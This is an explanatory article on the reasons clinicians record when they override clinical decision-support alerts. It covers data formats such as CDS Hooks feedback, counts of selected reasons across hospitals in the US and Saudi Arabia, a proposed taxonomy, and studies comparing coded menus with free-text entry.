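# Override reasons: what clinicians record when they dismiss decision-support alerts

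## What an override reason is and why hospitals collect it

Clinical software in hospitals and doctors' offices shows warnings and recommendations to clinicians while they work. These messages, called decision-support alerts, may concern two interacting drugs, an allergy on the patient's record or an overdue cancer screening test. A clinician who dismisses an alert and carries on has overridden it. Many systems then show a short list of explanations, a text box, or both. The override reason is whatever the clinician picks or types.

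Clinicians usually override some kinds of alert. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that clinicians overrode 91% of drug-drug interaction alerts in a year of data from ten US health organisations. Many of those decisions were probably sound, since harm rarely follows even when prescribers override the most serious warnings. But hospitals cannot tell from a log of dismissed alerts which decisions were sound and which were careless. The closest thing to an explanation in the log is the recorded reason, if there is one.

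### A warfarin order

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Doctors monitor its effect with a blood test called the international normalized ratio (INR), where a higher number means slower clotting. For most patients, the INR should be between 2 and 3, according to *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, a cohort study of warfarin and related drugs. Above 3.5, the risk of serious bleeding rises, including bleeding inside the skull, according to the review *Warfarin and Antibiotics*.

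The patient develops an infection, and the doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that can raise the INR in people on warfarin. Before the order goes through, an alert appears, naming the two drugs and the risk of bleeding. When the doctor chooses to override it, a list of reasons opens. The doctor clicks "will monitor", and the order goes to the pharmacy.

This may be good medicine. One option is to avoid such antibiotics in patients on warfarin, but Wright and colleagues note that a doctor may also reasonably lower the warfarin dose and check the INR more often. But in the systems they studied, reasons of this kind "simply log the user's intent", so the doctor still has to order the INR test separately and may forget. Only one of the ten organisations had built alerts that let a prescriber order the precaution directly, and only for a small number of interactions.

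*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a real alert of this type in a study of primary care practices in the Partners HealthCare network in Boston. The network's record system had three levels of interaction alert. The most serious required the prescriber to stop one of the drugs before going on, and the least serious was a notice that did not interrupt. At the middle level, the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing one of five responses: promising to monitor the patient, promising to adjust the dose as the alert advised, stating that the patient had taken the two drugs together before without trouble, stating that there was no reasonable alternative, or "other". The prescriber could also order follow-up laboratory tests when overriding, if the interaction called for them. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole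 accounted for 14 of the 496 overrides sampled.

### Kinds of alert and ways of asking

Interaction alerts are only one type. An allergy alert fires when the ordered drug matches an allergy on the patient's record. A dose alert fires when the amount is outside the usual range, or too high for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. A duplicate alert fires on a second order for the same drug or a closely related one, such as a second migraine drug of the same class. A care reminder instead recommends something that nobody has ordered yet, such as a mammogram, so overriding it means not ordering what it recommends.

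Each family of alerts needs its own override reasons. In the developers' forum thread *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, Raj M (2020) posted a card suggesting guidance on osteoporosis in postmenopausal women. The reasons for dismissing it included "Screening not wanted" and "Care plan reviewed", neither of which would make sense for the warfarin warning. Yet many hospitals use one list for every alert. Wright and colleagues found "patient is NOT pregnant" and "patient does not have stated allergy" among the choices for drug interaction alerts. Some organisations told them that their software could not hold separate lists, while others had never set any up.

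Some hospitals require clinicians to give a reason, while others let them close the alert without one. The reason may be a code from a fixed list, free text, or a code with a comment. If the field is optional, a blank may mean only that the clinician skipped it. Required fields can still contain meaningless entries. Earlier studies that Wright and colleagues cite found users typing a space or random characters to get past the screen.

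The Boston alert mixed these designs. Prescribers had to choose a coded reason, and those who chose "other" were supposed to add an explanation. In the sample of Slight and colleagues, they added nothing in 80 of the 98 overrides marked "other". Those 80 overrides can be counted as having a recorded reason, even though the record doesn't explain why the prescriber dismissed the alert. A figure for how often clinicians "give a reason" therefore means little without knowing what they were required to enter.

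### What the software stores

Hospitals that build alerts into their own record systems keep the results in their own databases, with no common format. HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data, has published a format for alerts from outside the record system. The format is part of its *CDS Hooks* specification, whose current version, 2.0.1, has trial-use status.

At set points in a clinician's work, such as signing an order, the health record sends a request to a decision-support service, usually with identifiers for the user and the patient. The service returns one or more "cards", each with a short summary and an urgency level (info, warning or critical). A card may also include a list of override reasons, which the health record should show when the clinician dismisses the card. The hospital may add its own reasons. HL7 does not prescribe a standard set, so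 two services that warn about the same pair of drugs can offer quite different reasons.

After the clinician has acted, the health record can send a feedback message to the service. For the warfarin order it would hold the following:

| Field | Status | Content in the warfarin example |
|---|---|---|
| card | required | the identifier of the card with the warning |
| outcome | required | "overridden" (the only other value is "accepted") |
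| override reason: code | required only if the clinician picked an item from the card's list | the code for "will monitor" |
| override reason: user comment | optional | anything the doctor typed, for example "INR on Thursday" |
| outcome timestamp | required | the date and time of the override |

A message can omit the override reason entirely. In HL7's example of a clinician who viewed a card and dismissed it without explanation, the valid message contains only the card's identifier, the outcome "overridden" and the time. The reason is still optional in the draft of version 3. Under HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*, an override reason that is present must contain a code, a comment or both.

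The feedback message has other gaps that matter to anyone who later relies on the data. It has no field for the clinician or the patient, so the service can connect a reason to a person only if it kept the original request and can match it to the card. The message records the time of the override but not when the card appeared on the screen, so it cannot alone give the dwell time, the interval between the alert's appearance and the response. If the clinician never touches the card, the health record sends nothing, so the service cannot distinguish a card that a doctor read and ignored from one that never reached the screen.

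### Four purposes for one field

Given how little the field holds, it has a lot of work to do. Wright and colleagues found the literature on why hospitals collect override reasons "scant", but they list four common purposes:

- to document that the prescriber knew of the danger and had grounds for going ahead, in case harm follows or a patient alleges malpractice;
- to tell others downstream, above all the pharmacist, who may then not need to telephone the prescriber about the order;
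- to influence the prescriber, who has to justify the decision;
- to collect data on which alerts clinicians override and why, so that the hospital can improve them.

The third purpose has the longest experimental record. *Requiring physicians to respond to computerized reminders improves their compliance* (Litzelman, Dittus and Miller, 1993) reports a six-month randomised trial at a general medicine practice in Indianapolis. All the doctors received computer-generated reminders about three cancer screening tests, and half of the teams also had to circle one of four answers on paper: "done/order today", "not applicable to this patient", "patient refused" or "next visit". Doctors who had to answer complied with 46% of reminders, compared with 38% in the control group. The gain came almost entirely from residents, who were still in training, and faculty doctors showed no significant change.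 The trial shows that requiring an answer can change behaviour, at least for reminders to order a screening test, but not whether it has the same effect on doctors who get a drug interaction warning while writing a prescription.

Problems arise when the same few words have to serve all four purposes. In the warfarin case, the pharmacist would like to know who will check the INR and on what day, but the code "will monitor" includes neither. A lawyer reading the record after a bleed would look for the doctor's thinking about this patient and find a stock phrase. The team that maintains the alerts wants to know whether this one was worth showing, but a doctor who found the warning helpful and planned a test leaves the same code as a doctor who found it a nuisance and clicked the top item.

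Typed reasons would supply some of the missing detail, but they take longer to write, are harder to count, and can contain sensitive information. Wright and colleagues left them out of their study partly because they had previously found protected health information and sometimes passwords in them. Making the field compulsory may help influence the prescriber, but it makes the data less reliable for everyone else, because some of the added answers will be whatever gets the order through fastest.

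Clinicians may also not be candid about their reasons. One hospital's list included "This alert is NOT useful", which is about the most helpful reason a prescriber could select for the team that maintains the alerts. But if the patient later bleeds and the record becomes part of a malpractice case, that selection looks like contempt for a correct warning. A doctor who considers both uses of the record has some reason to choose a blander option.

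Coded lists also group different kinds of cases together, as had already happened with the paper forms in Indianapolis. In *Physicians' reasons for failing to comply with computerized preventive care guidelines*, Litzelman and Tierney (1996) asked doctors to explain their answers. "Not applicable" covered patients who had had the test elsewhere, patients who were too ill and women who no longer had a uterus. The first and third reasons point to missing data that the clinic could correct. Deciding that a patient is too ill requires clinical judgement, and doctors also filed such patients under "next visit".

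Override reasons often do not reach the person they concern. According to Wright and colleagues, they rarely travel to outpatient pharmacies, and other users inside the hospital often cannot see them. Some lists offer "defer to pharmacist", but the software does not necessarily notify any pharmacist that the decision is now theirs. Wright and colleagues propose remedies that would largely split up the override reason field: monitoring orders that the prescriber can place from the alert, documentation that colleagues can read in the record, a named person who must accept any deferral, and a separate channel for complaints about the alert. They did not measure how well existing reasons serve any of the four purposes.

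### Four questions about a recorded reason

Researchers studying override reasons have to answer four questions that are easy to confuse: whether the clinician recorded a reason, whether the reason is true, whether the override was clinically right, and whether the clinician made any judgement before clicking.

A log shows whether a clinician recorded a reason. It is harder to check whether the reason is accurate, meaning true of the patient, the alert and what the clinician then did, and the difficulty depends on the wording. "Patient has already tolerated combination" is a claim about the past that the medication history may confirm or contradict. "Will monitor" is a promise, neither true nor false when the doctor clicks, so a researcher has to decide how long to wait before counting it as broken. Slight and colleagues allowed three weeks for an INR test, which is a long wait when an antibiotic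 course may last only one. "Benefit outweighs risk", a common item on other lists, is an opinion. A chart can make that opinion look unreasonable but can hardly show that the doctor did not hold it.

An override is appropriate if reviewers judge it clinically justified, even if the clinician's recorded reason is false. The clearest figures come from the Boston study, in which a physician and a pharmacist first screened the 496 overrides, mainly by how dangerous each pair of drugs was. The researchers classed 338 as appropriate. In 121 of these, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed the monitoring in only 43. By the study's definitions, the other 78 overrides were appropriate but had an inaccurate recorded reason. One could reasonably object that a combination which is safe only under monitoring stops being appropriate once nobody monitors it, but the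 researchers judged appropriateness before anyone looked for the test. The sample also came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the proportion may not hold for clinicians in general.

An override can also be a mistake even when the recorded reason is accurate. If the doctor in the warfarin example orders the INR test as promised, the reason is accurate. But the override may still have been a mistake if another antibiotic would have treated the infection without affecting the INR.

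An override reason doesn't show whether the doctor thought about the warning. A doctor who overrides from habit, with little or no reading, can still give a true reason by luck. "Will monitor" is true, for example, if the patient attends a clinic that checks the INR every week regardless. A doctor who weighed the risk carefully may give a poor reason because nothing on the list fitted. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one so that they can get on with the order, and a random "will monitor" looks the same in the log as a considered one.

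## Counts of the reasons clinicians select

The simplest way to study override reasons is to use hospital logs to count how often clinicians chose each listed reason. Wright and colleagues did this for drug interaction alerts at ten US organisations, which used record systems from three vendors. Each organisation searched its data for every interaction alert shown in 2016 and sent the researchers the totals. Of 3,096,348 alerts, clinicians overrode 2,825,785 and recorded a coded reason for 2,010,806 of those overrides, or 71%.

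Most of the lists had fewer than ten options, though they ranged from 3 to 100. The ten lists had 177 options in total, including repeats. "Benefit outweighs risk", for example, counts three times because three sites offered it in exactly those words, although the paper calls the 177 reasons "unique". To compare the sites, the researchers used card sorting, in which people group related items into piles and then revise the piles. They asked the sites about unclear options and ended with twelve categories.

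| Category | Times chosen | Share of recorded reasons | Sites offering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 795,990 | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 411,782 | 20.5% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 365,734 | 18.2% | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | 117,923 | 5.9% | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | 101,593 | 5.1% | 3 |
| Not related to drug interactions | 84,911 | 4.2% | 7 |
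| Alert is not the recipient's responsibility | 52,886 | 2.6% | 4 |
| Not ordering a medication | 51,570 | 2.6% | 2 |
| Agreement, though alert was overridden | 11,969 | 0.6% | 3 |
| See comments | 8,387 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Order is urgent | 5,220 | 0.3% | 4 |
| Error in data | 2,841 | 0.1% | 2 |

The first three categories make up 78% of the recorded reasons and 56% of all overrides. The paper describes the 78% as a share of all overrides, but that figure excludes overrides with no coded reason. Having no coded reason was the most common outcome. It occurred 814,979 times, slightly more often than clinicians chose a reason in the "will monitor" category. Some of the overrides without a coded reason may have had a typed comment, which the study did not collect.

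The categories also group together options that mean different things. "Not clinically significant" includes "Inaccurate warning", which is a complaint about the alert, "Low risk", which is a judgement about the patient, and "Reason Reviewed", which does not explain the override. A hospital that wanted to know how many of its warnings were wrong would need a separate count for each option, but the published counts are given only by category.

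### Required and optional reasons

Two of the ten sites required a reason for every interaction override. One of them was by far the busiest, with 1,335,764 overrides, and supplied about two thirds of all recorded reasons. Together the two supplied 76%. The pooled table therefore mostly describes what clinicians clicked at two organisations where they could not proceed without clicking something. Weighting the sites equally might change the ranking, partly because half of them did not offer the top category, but the paper does not break the categories down by site.

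At the eight sites where a reason was optional, clinicians gave one for about 37% of overrides. Two of these sites offered three options each, but clinicians gave a reason for 8% of overrides at one and 82% at the other. At the site with 100 options, they gave one for 12%. The number of options alone does not explain these differences, and Wright and colleagues had no data on how the lists looked on the screen or whether users had to scroll.

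Optional reasons may not be more representative than compulsory ones. They come only from clinicians who chose to answer, perhaps because they had something to say or the alert looked serious.

The choice of denominator also affects how often clinicians appear to document a reason. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions in a hospital's review system, of which 25,844 (21%) had a documented reason for keeping the original. But physicians revised 50,418 of the prescriptions and presumably had nothing to justify for those. If all the documented reasons belong to the 73,496 prescriptions they left unchanged, the share is 35%, close to the figure for the eight American sites.

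### Reasons that do not fit the alert

The researchers judged that 89 of the 177 options had nothing to do with drug interactions, including "patient is NOT pregnant", "Barrett's Esophagus" and "Clearance wrong due to wrong weight". Clinicians still chose unrelated options 84,911 times in response to interaction alerts. These choices made up about 4% of all recorded reasons.

Such an entry may be true, since the patient may well not be pregnant, but it is not an accurate reason for the override because it does not address the warning. The 4% is a minimum estimate of inaccurate reasons because it leaves out careless clicks on relevant options such as "will monitor". This check also could not detect inaccurate reasons at the three sites that offered no irrelevant options.

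The minimum is slightly uncertain, however, because the researchers put "Will cancel the NSAID" among the irrelevant options. That was a valid answer if the prescriber planned to stop the NSAID, a painkiller such as ibuprofen. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022), a review of 34 studies, lists NSAIDs among the drugs that most often set off interaction alerts. Without counts for individual options, readers cannot tell how many of the 84,911 entries were valid answers of this kind.

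A similar calculation is possible with logs from two hospitals in Riyadh. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted alerts of all types from June 2015 to December 2017. Physicians overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts, or 95%. They chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" as the reason 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts. They must therefore have chosen it for at least 19,510 alerts of other types, and for more if they gave a different reason for any interaction override.

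After showing the list, the Riyadh software prompted physicians to type a reason. They did so for 13,461 overrides, about 0.3% of the total, and 9,158 of those entries (68%) were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". That percentage can't be applied to the coded reasons, because so few physicians typed anything.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) uses a more recent log from one of the ten US organisations, the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. It covers 101,492 allergy alerts shown to prescribers in 2023, of which they overrode 98.9%. The most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (43%), followed by "Chart Review: No action" (29%). Wright and colleagues had placed the second phrase under "not ordering a medication", but the Birmingham allergy alert interrupts a clinician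 who is entering an order. Taken literally, the reason recorded for 28,782 overrides is therefore inconsistent with the order that triggered the alert.

### Promised actions and deferred decisions

In the American table, "will monitor", "dose adjusted" and "agreement" together account for 45% of recorded reasons. Most of the options in these groups describe something the prescriber has yet to do, largely because an interaction alert appears while the clinician is placing the order. There is no effect to monitor yet, so an honest prescriber can usually record only an intention. Chart reviews are needed to check whether the monitoring follows.

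The "agreement" category includes overrides by prescribers who accepted the warning, although the log counts them as dismissals. In some of the systems, users could not stop a patient's existing drug from within the alert. A prescriber who wanted to replace it with the new drug had to override the alert, select "Order this agent, will stop other drug" and then remember to stop the old one.

Some override reasons leave it unclear whether the prescriber has already acted. "Have adjusted or will adjust dose" covers both a prescriber who has halved the warfarin dose and one who plans to do so later. A pharmacist would have to check the order to find out which.

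The same pattern appears with an alert that recommends treatment. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports on an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It fired 1,243 times and was overridden 742 times. Users promised to repeat the blood pressure measurement in 283 cases, to review the chart in 188, to discuss the matter with the patient in 179 and to order a different dose in 11. These promises account for 89% of overrides, but the only other choice on the list was "other", so a doctor who thought the recommendation was wrong had no coded way to record it. Some did object in typed comments. Users could also press "remind me next visit" instead of overriding, and they did so 182 times, in 18 cases more than once.

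Reasons that defer to someone else raise a different problem. Wright and colleagues describe the category "alert is not the recipient's responsibility" as potentially troublesome. It arises when several people share an order, as when a transplant team decides on a drug and a junior doctor enters it. The alert then goes to the junior doctor, who may have neither the authority to change the treatment nor the knowledge to defend it. "Defer to primary physician" is a natural answer in that position, but the physician, like the pharmacist in "defer to pharmacist", may never learn of the deferral.

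The total of 52,886 entries in this category overstates how often clinicians passed a decision to someone who never saw the alert. Some entries, such as "Contacted Prescriber & Confirmed Order" and "Spoke with Transplant Service", describe conversations that had supposedly already taken place. Others refer to a protocol or treatment plan that the institution had approved in advance. The published data give no way to correct the total.

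### Different lists in Riyadh and Medina

In a study from Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, physicians selected "Physician Approved Override" as the reason for 43% of overrides and "No Overridden Reason Selected" for another 38%, or about 1.6 million overrides. The software required them to choose an entry from a menu, but because the menu included "No Overridden Reason Selected", they could meet the requirement without giving a reason.

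The rest of the Riyadh list is not much more informative. "Physician Clinical Judgement" accounted for 5.5% of overrides and "Physician Addressed" for 3%. In all, 61% of overrides had a reason of this sort, consisting of a profession and a claim that somebody approved, reviewed, judged or discussed the order. None of these options mentions the patient's condition or the treatment plan.

The reasons recorded in Medina look much more clinical. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined interaction alerts shown to prescribers at a 326-bed tertiary hospital there in 2020. Physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts. In 33% of overrides they said they would monitor the patient, in 27% that they would adjust the dose, and in 26% that the patient had already tolerated the combination. They gave no reason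 in 13%. Only 13 overrides had the reason "no reasonable alternatives", and 45 had a typed explanation.

The Riyadh menu had no option for monitoring, dose adjustment or previous tolerance, so nobody there could have selected one. The counts therefore don't show that physicians in Medina think harder about their prescriptions. The Medina categories closely match the five responses on the Boston alert that Slight and colleagues studied. The investigators in Medina also grouped the documented reasons into themes before counting them, so the percentages partly reflect their decisions. The alerts also differed, since Medina's were all about interactions, while 80% of those in Riyadh concerned duplicate drugs. A physician in Riyadh who made up a 9-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate alerts with one prescription.

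Duplicate alerts need their own override reasons. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and listed the reasons reported for each type of alert. For duplicate alerts, prescribers said that they were moving the patient from one drug to another or that the patient needed two strengths of the same drug. For pregnancy alerts, they said that the patient was not pregnant or could not become pregnant. Formulary alerts suggest a substitute from the hospital's or insurer's preferred list, and prescribers said that the patient had not tolerated the substitute or that the insurance did not allow it. Most of these reasons could be checked, and some indicate that a rule or record needs correcting. The Riyadh menu included none of the reasons specific to duplicate drugs, although duplicate alerts were four fifths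 of the total.

For interaction and allergy alerts, the review found vaguer answers, above all "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated before". Poly and colleagues call these the most common reasons, but their table lists which studies reported each reason, not how many overrides cited it. Nine studies reported "will monitor as recommended" for interaction alerts, and the Boston researcher David Bates co-authored seven of them. The phrase may recur partly because one research network repeatedly studied the same family of systems.

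### A shared set of categories

Many studies of overrides do not report reasons. Villa Zapata and colleagues found them in only 18 of the 34 interaction studies they reviewed. Where studies do report reasons, the wording differs between hospitals' lists, and research teams group the reasons differently. To compare how often its doctors and doctors elsewhere complain of inaccurate alerts, a hospital first has to work out whether "Erroneous Alert", "Not applicable" and "Disagree with recommendation" mean the same thing. Even then, a lower count may only mean that the hospital's list does not include that complaint.

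*An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, July 2024) proposes common categories for the reasons clinicians give when they override patient-centred clinical decision support (PC CDS). The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded the work. Boxwala and colleagues argue that without common categories, analysing overrides is inefficient and lessons from one institution do not carry over easily to another. They collected the override reasons in 30 articles and another 150 from three health systems, two developers of decision support and one vendor of health records. They sorted these into draft groups, interviewed four experts and revised the groups. They then interviewed six more people, including clinicians and patient representatives, and finally tested the result on typed reasons from another study.

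The taxonomy has six domains, divided into 27 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains | Examples of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation does not apply to the patient | 7 | "Patient is not pregnant"; "Patient tolerated before" |
| It arrives in the wrong context | 4 | "I have not yet seen the patient"; "I am not the attending physician" |
| The recipient disagrees because of the evidence | 4 | "Physician objection to guidelines"; "per protocol" |
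| The recipient is concerned about health outcomes | 3 | "Will monitor"; "Benefit outweighs risk" |
| It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | 3 | "Cultural concerns"; "Anxiety/fear" |
| It is not convenient or feasible | 6 | "Cost concerns"; "Equipment or supplies not available" |

The last two domains cover patients' reasons for refusing, which the interaction lists mostly lack. Existing software often offers only "patient refused", although a patient who cannot afford a test needs different help from one who is afraid of it. Boxwala and colleagues keep unexplained refusal as a separate category, outside the six domains, and discourage its use. They drew partly on research into why patients decline medical advice, because none of the articles on decision support dealt with tools used by patients. They had no example from a working system for two of the subdomains.

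Assigning reasons to shared categories still takes judgement. Wright and colleagues put "Low risk" under "not clinically significant", while the AHRQ taxonomy lists it under "benefits outweigh risks". "Contraindicated" is harder to classify. Wright and colleagues read it as agreement with the warning that the drug is unsafe for the patient. Boxwala and colleagues read it as grounds for rejecting a recommendation, because the patient has a condition that makes the recommended treatment unsuitable. Both readings are sensible, but which one applies depends on whether the alert objected to an order or proposed one. An analyst who has the reasons without the alerts could easily reverse the meaning.

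The taxonomy also combines completed and planned actions in its subdomain for action taken to reduce a risk. It groups "Follow-up action(s) taken" with "Will monitor", so a hospital that reported only the standard categories would lose a distinction that a safety auditor would want to keep.

Boxwala and colleagues intend the taxonomy for analysis and say its terms are too general to show to clinicians as choices. They suggest that friendlier wording could later become part of standards such as HL7's *CDS Hooks*. The taxonomy has had no formal validation. It would be most useful now if hospitals mapped their lists of override reasons to it and published the original wording, with counts for each option and each type of alert.

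### Truth and thought in the logs

Better categories would make the counts easier to compare, but the recorded reasons could still be inaccurate. Alanazi and colleagues conclude from the promises to monitor and adjust doses that physicians were ready to deal with the consequences of about 58% of alerts. Their data show only that physicians recorded reasons under those headings. Poly and colleagues are more careful, and note that nothing confirmed that the physicians were aware of the potential harm or had monitored the patient. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a review of 44 studies by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), similarly reports that common reasons such as "Will monitor" gave little insight into alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings.

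An override with a vague reason can still be appropriate. In Riyadh, two pharmacists examined the records behind 307 overrides and judged 244 of them (79%) appropriate, in a system where the usual reason was "Physician Approved Override". They chose similar numbers of overrides from most alert types, so the 79% does not describe all 4.2 million overrides.

The Birmingham study also compared the alerts with records of the drugs patients had received. In 70% of allergy alerts, the patient had been given the same drug before, and in 52% they had been given it after the allergy was recorded. "Patient tolerated before" might have been a true and useful reason in many of those cases, but tolerance does not appear in any of the nine most frequent reasons, which cover about 95% of those recorded. In most cases, clinicians instead wrote that they would take precautions.

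The figures also don't establish whether the prescribers had those grounds in mind. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients who had already received the drug and 98.8% for the others, though one would expect a larger difference if they were weighing each patient's history. The severity of the recorded reaction also made little difference, with 98.5% of alerts overridden when it was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. In informal conversations, physicians told Masud and colleagues that they learn to expect these false alarms and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Habit would produce rates like these, but so would careful reading if nearly all of the alerts were wrong, and only 9.7% of them involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list.

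## Comparisons of different ways of asking for a reason

The reasons clinicians select from a list reflect both what they thought and what the list allowed them to record. To separate the two, researchers have to vary how they ask for a reason. Only a few have done so, mostly by comparing a fixed list with a text box, or a general list with one written for the specific alert.

### A list or a text box

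*Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (Seidling, Paterno and colleagues, 2010) compared two inpatient prescribing systems that used the same database of drug interactions. One offered coded reasons and the other had a text box. This was a natural experiment, since the researchers did not assign anyone to either system. The study included only alerts that both sites issued and that physicians had to acknowledge, which came to 15,636 in a year.

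The reasons recorded at the coded site matched those at the free-text site only 46% of the time. This figure compares the two sets of records with each other, not with patients' charts, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose doctors at the coded site usually answer the warfarin warning with "will monitor", while doctors at the free-text site usually type "only a three-day course". All of these reasons may be true even though they don't match. The figure also can't show what a physician who clicked "will monitor" would have typed, because each override was recorded in only one form.

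The match also depends on how the researchers sorted the typed text. They found 209 different ways of writing "will monitor as recommended", and many entries contained typing and spelling errors. Someone sorting more strictly would have treated some of those phrases as separate reasons and found fewer matches.

The shared database and the restriction to common alerts make it unlikely that the two groups of physicians were responding to different warnings. But the sites may have differed in other ways. One may have had sicker patients, or pharmacists who telephoned about vague entries. Physicians at two hospitals with identical lists would also disagree to some extent, and without a comparison of two such hospitals there is no way to tell how much of the mismatch came from the format. Seidling and colleagues reasonably conclude that the choice of format may substantially distort the data,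 but the 54% that did not match does not measure the distortion.

Physicians with the text box gave many reasons that were not among the other site's coded options, and they often called the alert inappropriate and explained why. This result depends less on the sites being alike, because physicians at the other site had no code for those reasons, whatever they thought of the alert.

Similar gaps appear within single alerts, where they cannot be due to differences between hospitals. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, users of the kidney disease alert typed 98 comments. Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that the decision belonged to another physician, but the list offered neither reason. Slight and colleagues examined 18 typed explanations for overriding the Boston interaction alert. In six of them, prescribers said that another clinician had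 recommended the drug, which none of the coded responses covered.

Adding the missing option may not capture these complaints. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, a 2018 study of six intensive care units at one US hospital, looked at a system whose options included "Inaccurate warning". Clinicians chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1%. They may have considered most of the alerts accurate, or they may have stopped reading the list. The system also blocked comments once a clinician had picked a code, so those who chose "Inaccurate warning" could not explain what was wrong with the alert.

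### A menu in a simulated clinic

Text boxes often produce no explanation. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Prescribers had to type a reason for any alert classed as critical, but 53% of the replies were blank, possibly because the software accepted the space bar or enter key as a reply. Pharmacists on the research team rated only 20% of the replies to critical alerts as useful, meaning that the prescriber clearly knew about the interaction and had taken steps to prevent harm. The paper suggested that drop-down menus might improve communication.

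*Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared an original design that had a text box with a new one that offered a menu of predefined reasons. Twenty prescribers used both designs in a simulated prescribing system, in balanced order. The new design also changed the timing of the override step and the way prescribers navigated to it.

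With the new design, the number of appropriate reasons rose by a median of 3.0 per prescriber, judged by criteria the researchers had set in advance. Prescribers also rated the new design more efficient. On first use, however, five had difficulty finding the override mechanism, and three thought they could not override the alert at all. In a real hospital, that misunderstanding could lead a prescriber to withhold a drug the patient needs.

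Russ and colleagues credit the menu with the improvement, but they also changed timing and navigation, so the study cannot isolate the menu's effect. The outcome was also a count, not a percentage, so a prescriber who left the text box empty three times and later clicked three suitable menu items would improve by three without ever having typed a bad reason.

An earlier simulation by the same team (Russ, Zillich and colleagues, 2014) gives an idea of how such sessions run. In *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, 20 VA prescribers worked through three invented patients in each of two half-hour sessions, at least two weeks apart. The prescribers knew the researchers were comparing alert designs. For two of the three patients they had to think aloud, and a researcher reminded them if they fell silent during an alert. The redesigned alerts cut the median number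 of prescribing errors from four to two.

Under those conditions prescribers probably attend more closely to alerts than they would in a busy clinic. This affects both designs, so it does not by itself explain a difference between them, but it makes the size of any gain in real practice hard to predict. Invented patients also have no later test results, so a simulation cannot show whether a prescriber who chose "will monitor" would have done so.

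### Lists written for the type of alert

Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues tested the content of the list of reasons in a working order-entry system (*Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, 2015). They randomised 22 clinicians into two cohorts, which used a customised and a non-customised configuration in opposite orders. Clinicians could also type a reason. The study covered 1,829 alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions, all of which required a response.

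A response counted as appropriate if it fitted the type of alert. "Patient is NOT pregnant" would fail as an answer to the warfarin warning, while "will monitor" would pass even if nobody ordered an INR test. The measure therefore does not show whether the override was clinically justified.

Some typed replies acknowledged the alert without explaining the decision. Dekarske and colleagues classed these as indeterminate and analysed the results with them counted as appropriate, counted as inappropriate, and excluded. The customised configuration had the higher rate of appropriate responses in all three analyses. The intensive care study mentioned above gives the gain from customised lists as approximately 12%, but does not specify whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase. A starting rate of 60% would rise to 72% under the first reading and to about 67% under the second.

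The result was weaker among clinicians who started with the non-customised list, for whom the difference was not statistically significant when indeterminate replies counted as inappropriate (p = 0.103). This may be because these clinicians typed more bare acknowledgements once they had the customised list. Clinicians as a whole did type more with the customised list, which is surprising if its options fitted the alerts better. The researchers found no difference in nonsensical replies. Only 22 clinicians responded, to about 83 alerts each on average, so the habits of a few people could have greatly affected any of these figures.

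### Better-looking reasons and true ones

Limiting the list to relevant reasons can make the recorded answers look more appropriate even if clinicians think no harder about them. If a doctor picks at random from ten reasons, five of which make sense for an interaction alert, about half of the answers will look appropriate. If the hospital removes the other five options, all of them will, even though the doctor reads no more of the alert than before. The records also become harder to audit, because irrelevant answers, such as one about pregnancy, no longer reveal careless clicks.

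The simulated study has a similar weakness. The research team chose both the menu options and the criteria for an appropriate reason, so the menu was likely to score well. A typed "ok" would presumably fail those criteria even if the prescriber had considered the risk carefully.

The best argument for a menu is that it lets doctors record their real reasons quickly. A doctor who has checked that the patient took both drugs together last year may type "ok" to save time. If the menu includes "patient has already tolerated combination", the same doctor can select it with one click. That reason is as true as "ok" and more useful to the pharmacist.

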